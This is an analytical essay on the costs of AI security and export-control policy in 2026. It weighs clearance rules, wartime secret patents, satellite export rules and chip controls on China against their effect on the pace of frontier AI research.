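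In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In early October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. According to Mint, prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. Asianet Newsable reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States but did not call it state-sponsored.

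Stronger protection for weights would not have prevented either case. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains why research methods are harder to guard than weights. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief can sometimes learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A company that wants to keep its methods from a foreign state therefore has to restrict what its researchers tell one another.

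The Manhattan Project also had to choose between secrecy and speed. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each scientist to know only what their job required, but Robert Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium at Los Alamos where scientists from different divisions could discuss the whole problem. He accepted a greater risk of leaks in return for faster work, and there were in fact Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

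### Rules about who may do the research

An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, so a rule that only cleared staff may work on frontier models would exclude many researchers. Developers do not publish their employees' nationalities. The nearest public measure is a study by the think tank MacroPolo of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among top authors working at American institutions, about 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States, and the rest elsewhere. The total with first degrees from abroad, over 60 percent, overstates the share of foreign nationals, because some of these people have since become citizens and some Americans study abroad. It also includes researchers at universities, not just companies.

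Suppose that 40 percent of a developer's researchers are not citizens and that research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, since doubling a team rarely doubles its output. A rule excluding noncitizens would cut research speed to √0.6, or about 77 percent, of its previous level. The loss would be about 3.4 points a year, more than twice the loss from a 10 percent slowdown. If the rule applied only to people with direct access to the weights, most researchers could keep working.

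Researchers also lose time waiting for clearances. If they stay at a company for three years on average and wait six months, they spend a sixth of their employment unable to do the work the company hired them for.

Excluded researchers may also help a rival. In 1950 the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. An AI researcher who loses access today could likewise take years of experience to a foreign laboratory.

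The arrest at OpenAI shows how nationality rules can miss the people they are meant to stop. The engineer is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic exempted permanent residents. A similar rule would not have covered him but would have excluded many people who had done nothing wrong.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

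The best evidence on how compulsory secrecy affects research comes from patents. Under a law of July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, face up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened to the companies that received them and to other inventors who might have built on their work.

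Gross compared how companies' patenting changed after the war with the share of their wartime applications that the patent office had made secret. Companies with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Most of the effect came from small companies and those without government research contracts. The companies may have done less research or kept more of it to themselves, but Gross thinks the pattern suggests they did less research.

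The effect on other inventors is harder to isolate, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually drew over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross addressed this by using the date secrecy ended. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from June 1945 for only a few months. He compared both the earlier and later inventions with other patents from their own field and year.

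Among companies without government research contracts, secret applications from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to receive a later citation. The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy apparently delayed other inventors but did not permanently keep them from using the ideas. Government contractors showed no such effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

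Secrecy also kept ideas from spreading, as intended. New technical words from the titles of secret patents spread through books and other patents only after the secrecy orders ended.

The results for companies apply best to a rule that stops a developer from selling a model. Gross found that almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of Du Pont, a chemical company. An AI developer under such a rule would lose the income from a model it had already paid to train. Large developers with government contracts resemble the companies that suffered least, though these developers sell far more to commercial customers than to the federal government.

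The results on other inventors apply less well to AI. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret, so a government secrecy order would withhold less information than it did in 1940. Academic and open-weight researchers would suffer more because they rely on what companies publish. Delays as long as the wartime ones would also do far more damage in a fast-moving field. Secret patent applications from 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer to be granted, and at the recent pace the AI frontier rises by more than 37 points in that time.

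### Satellites under arms-export rules

For American satellite makers, the main danger of export controls was losing foreign sales. In 1998, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, effective March 1999. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the measure, argues that the change encouraged foreign manufacturers to build a separate supply chain. They sold "ITAR-free" satellites, which let buyers avoid the American arms-export rules known as ITAR. In 2007, for example, a Chinese rocket launched one built by the European company Thales Alenia Space.

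A widely repeated industry estimate puts the American share of commercial communications satellites at 83 percent before the export rules changed around 1999 and about 50 percent afterwards. The estimate includes no comparison with a similar industry that escaped the rules, and other conditions changed at about the same time. European makers merged into stronger competitors, the telecommunications boom collapsed, and a strong dollar made American satellites more expensive. The rules probably reduced American companies' sales, but the estimate cannot show by how much. Congress thought the harm serious enough to reverse course in 2013, and most commercial satellites left the arms list the following year.

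Foreign customers of American AI now have a similar reason to look for alternatives, because the June order cut them off from Anthropic's best models overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises states that depend on American models to keep copies of open-weight ones and enough computing capacity to run them. This fallback is expensive, as Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running Kimi K3, but it would be enough to keep a ministry or a bank working through a shutdown.

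The comparison is limited because the satellite rules applied to every sale for 15 years, whereas the June order covered two models and lasted 18 days. One shutdown is unlikely to cut developers' income enough to slow research, but repeated shutdowns could, because customers who have built their systems around another supplier may not come back.

### Chip controls as a way to slow China

A government can also try to improve its position by slowing its rival. The Biden administration began blocking sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its restricted chip with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the chip ban rather than a lack of money.

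With a fifth of the leader's compute and the same methods, a follower is roughly ln 5 / ln 30 = 0.47 years behind, or nearly six months. With a ninth, which is Parrack's estimate for China, it is nearly eight months behind. Both results are close to China's average lag of seven months. The match may be partly coincidental, because national totals don't measure the compute used for any one model, and Chinese developers reduce their lag by learning from American ones. China might also have had less compute than the United States even without the controls, since its companies have less to spend. But the estimate suggests that the controls have delayed China by months rather than years, and that its lag will grow only if the difference in compute keeps widening.

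Critics of chip export controls argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's engineers did rewrite low-level software to cope with the H800's slow connections. However, the company published many of its methods, so American developers could use them on far more chips. Efficient training also saves money, so developers have a reason to pursue it even when chips are plentiful.

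The growth of China's own chip industry is a stronger objection. According to Townhall, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Some of this growth came from Beijing's policies. In 2025, Chinese regulators told companies to avoid one of Nvidia's chips. Washington offered better ones the following year, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped. Huawei might therefore have grown quickly even if Washington had relaxed its controls earlier. Huawei's shipment figures also don't show how fast its chips are compared with Nvidia's.

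American and allied suppliers lose sales. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026 but has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits on chips, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

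Whether these lost sales slow American progress at the frontier depends on demand elsewhere. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to American developers instead of Chinese ones, so the controls may even help American developers. In a slump, the lost sales would leave chipmakers with less money to develop the next generation of chips.

OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits, which would also hold back its cheaper Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware quotes competition expert Max von Thun, who thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere but that their commercial interests also matter.

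### Chip export law in December 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department set terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the terms included outside review of the chips and limits tied to sales in the United States. Trump also linked approval to a 25 percent fee. Nvidia later stopped the sales, and its newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for overseas data centres that give a Chinese company computing power above a set threshold. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard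 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would need more than five months to perform the amount of computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2 Thinking.

The rule may face a court challenge, since the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The rule also formally repeals Biden's 2025 framework for exporting chips and closed model weights, which the government never enforced.

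Congress was about to go further. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed, Senator Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Match Act would extend limits on chipmaking equipment to allied suppliers, after a period of negotiation with their governments.
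- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or another way to detect diversion.

None of the three measures had become law by 4 December, when Eastland reported that Congress was expected to publish the defence bill's final text soon. The bill has passed every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law. The administration had given lawmakers technical comments on some of them but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

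### Whether security protects progress at home

Supporters of strict security can accept that it slows research and still argue that it protects progress, because a country loses its lead if its best models are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The measured lead between public models is only months, though the lead between internal models could be larger.

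If security measures slow research by 10 percent, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If theft would wipe out a six-month lead, the measures are worthwhile when they remove a yearly risk of theft greater than one in five. A larger internal lead would justify them at a lower risk. The risk would have to be higher if the leader could soon rebuild its lead with a new model, or if the rival could learn nearly as much from customer access, former employees and published papers.

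This calculation concerns only the gap in AI between the United States and China. If China copied an American model, American developers would still have it and could keep improving it. Keeping the United States ahead is therefore a good reason to accept the delays that security causes, but justifying them as a way to advance the frontier faster would require evidence that theft would slow American research.

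Theft of a model could slow frontier progress. A thief could sell cheap access to the model and reduce its developer's income. An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to damage them or corrupt the training data, which would set back the developer's work. A serious theft could also lead Washington to hastily impose much harsher controls. Early precautions would save more time than they took if they prevented a theft that would have led to a rule excluding 40 percent of researchers.

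Public money and expertise could also reduce the cost of SL5 to developers, though researchers would still have to work under the restrictions. RAND expects that SL5 will require help from national-security agencies, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to prepare the buildings and hardware now, so they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Developers could then delay most of the loss in research speed until their models were valuable enough to justify it.
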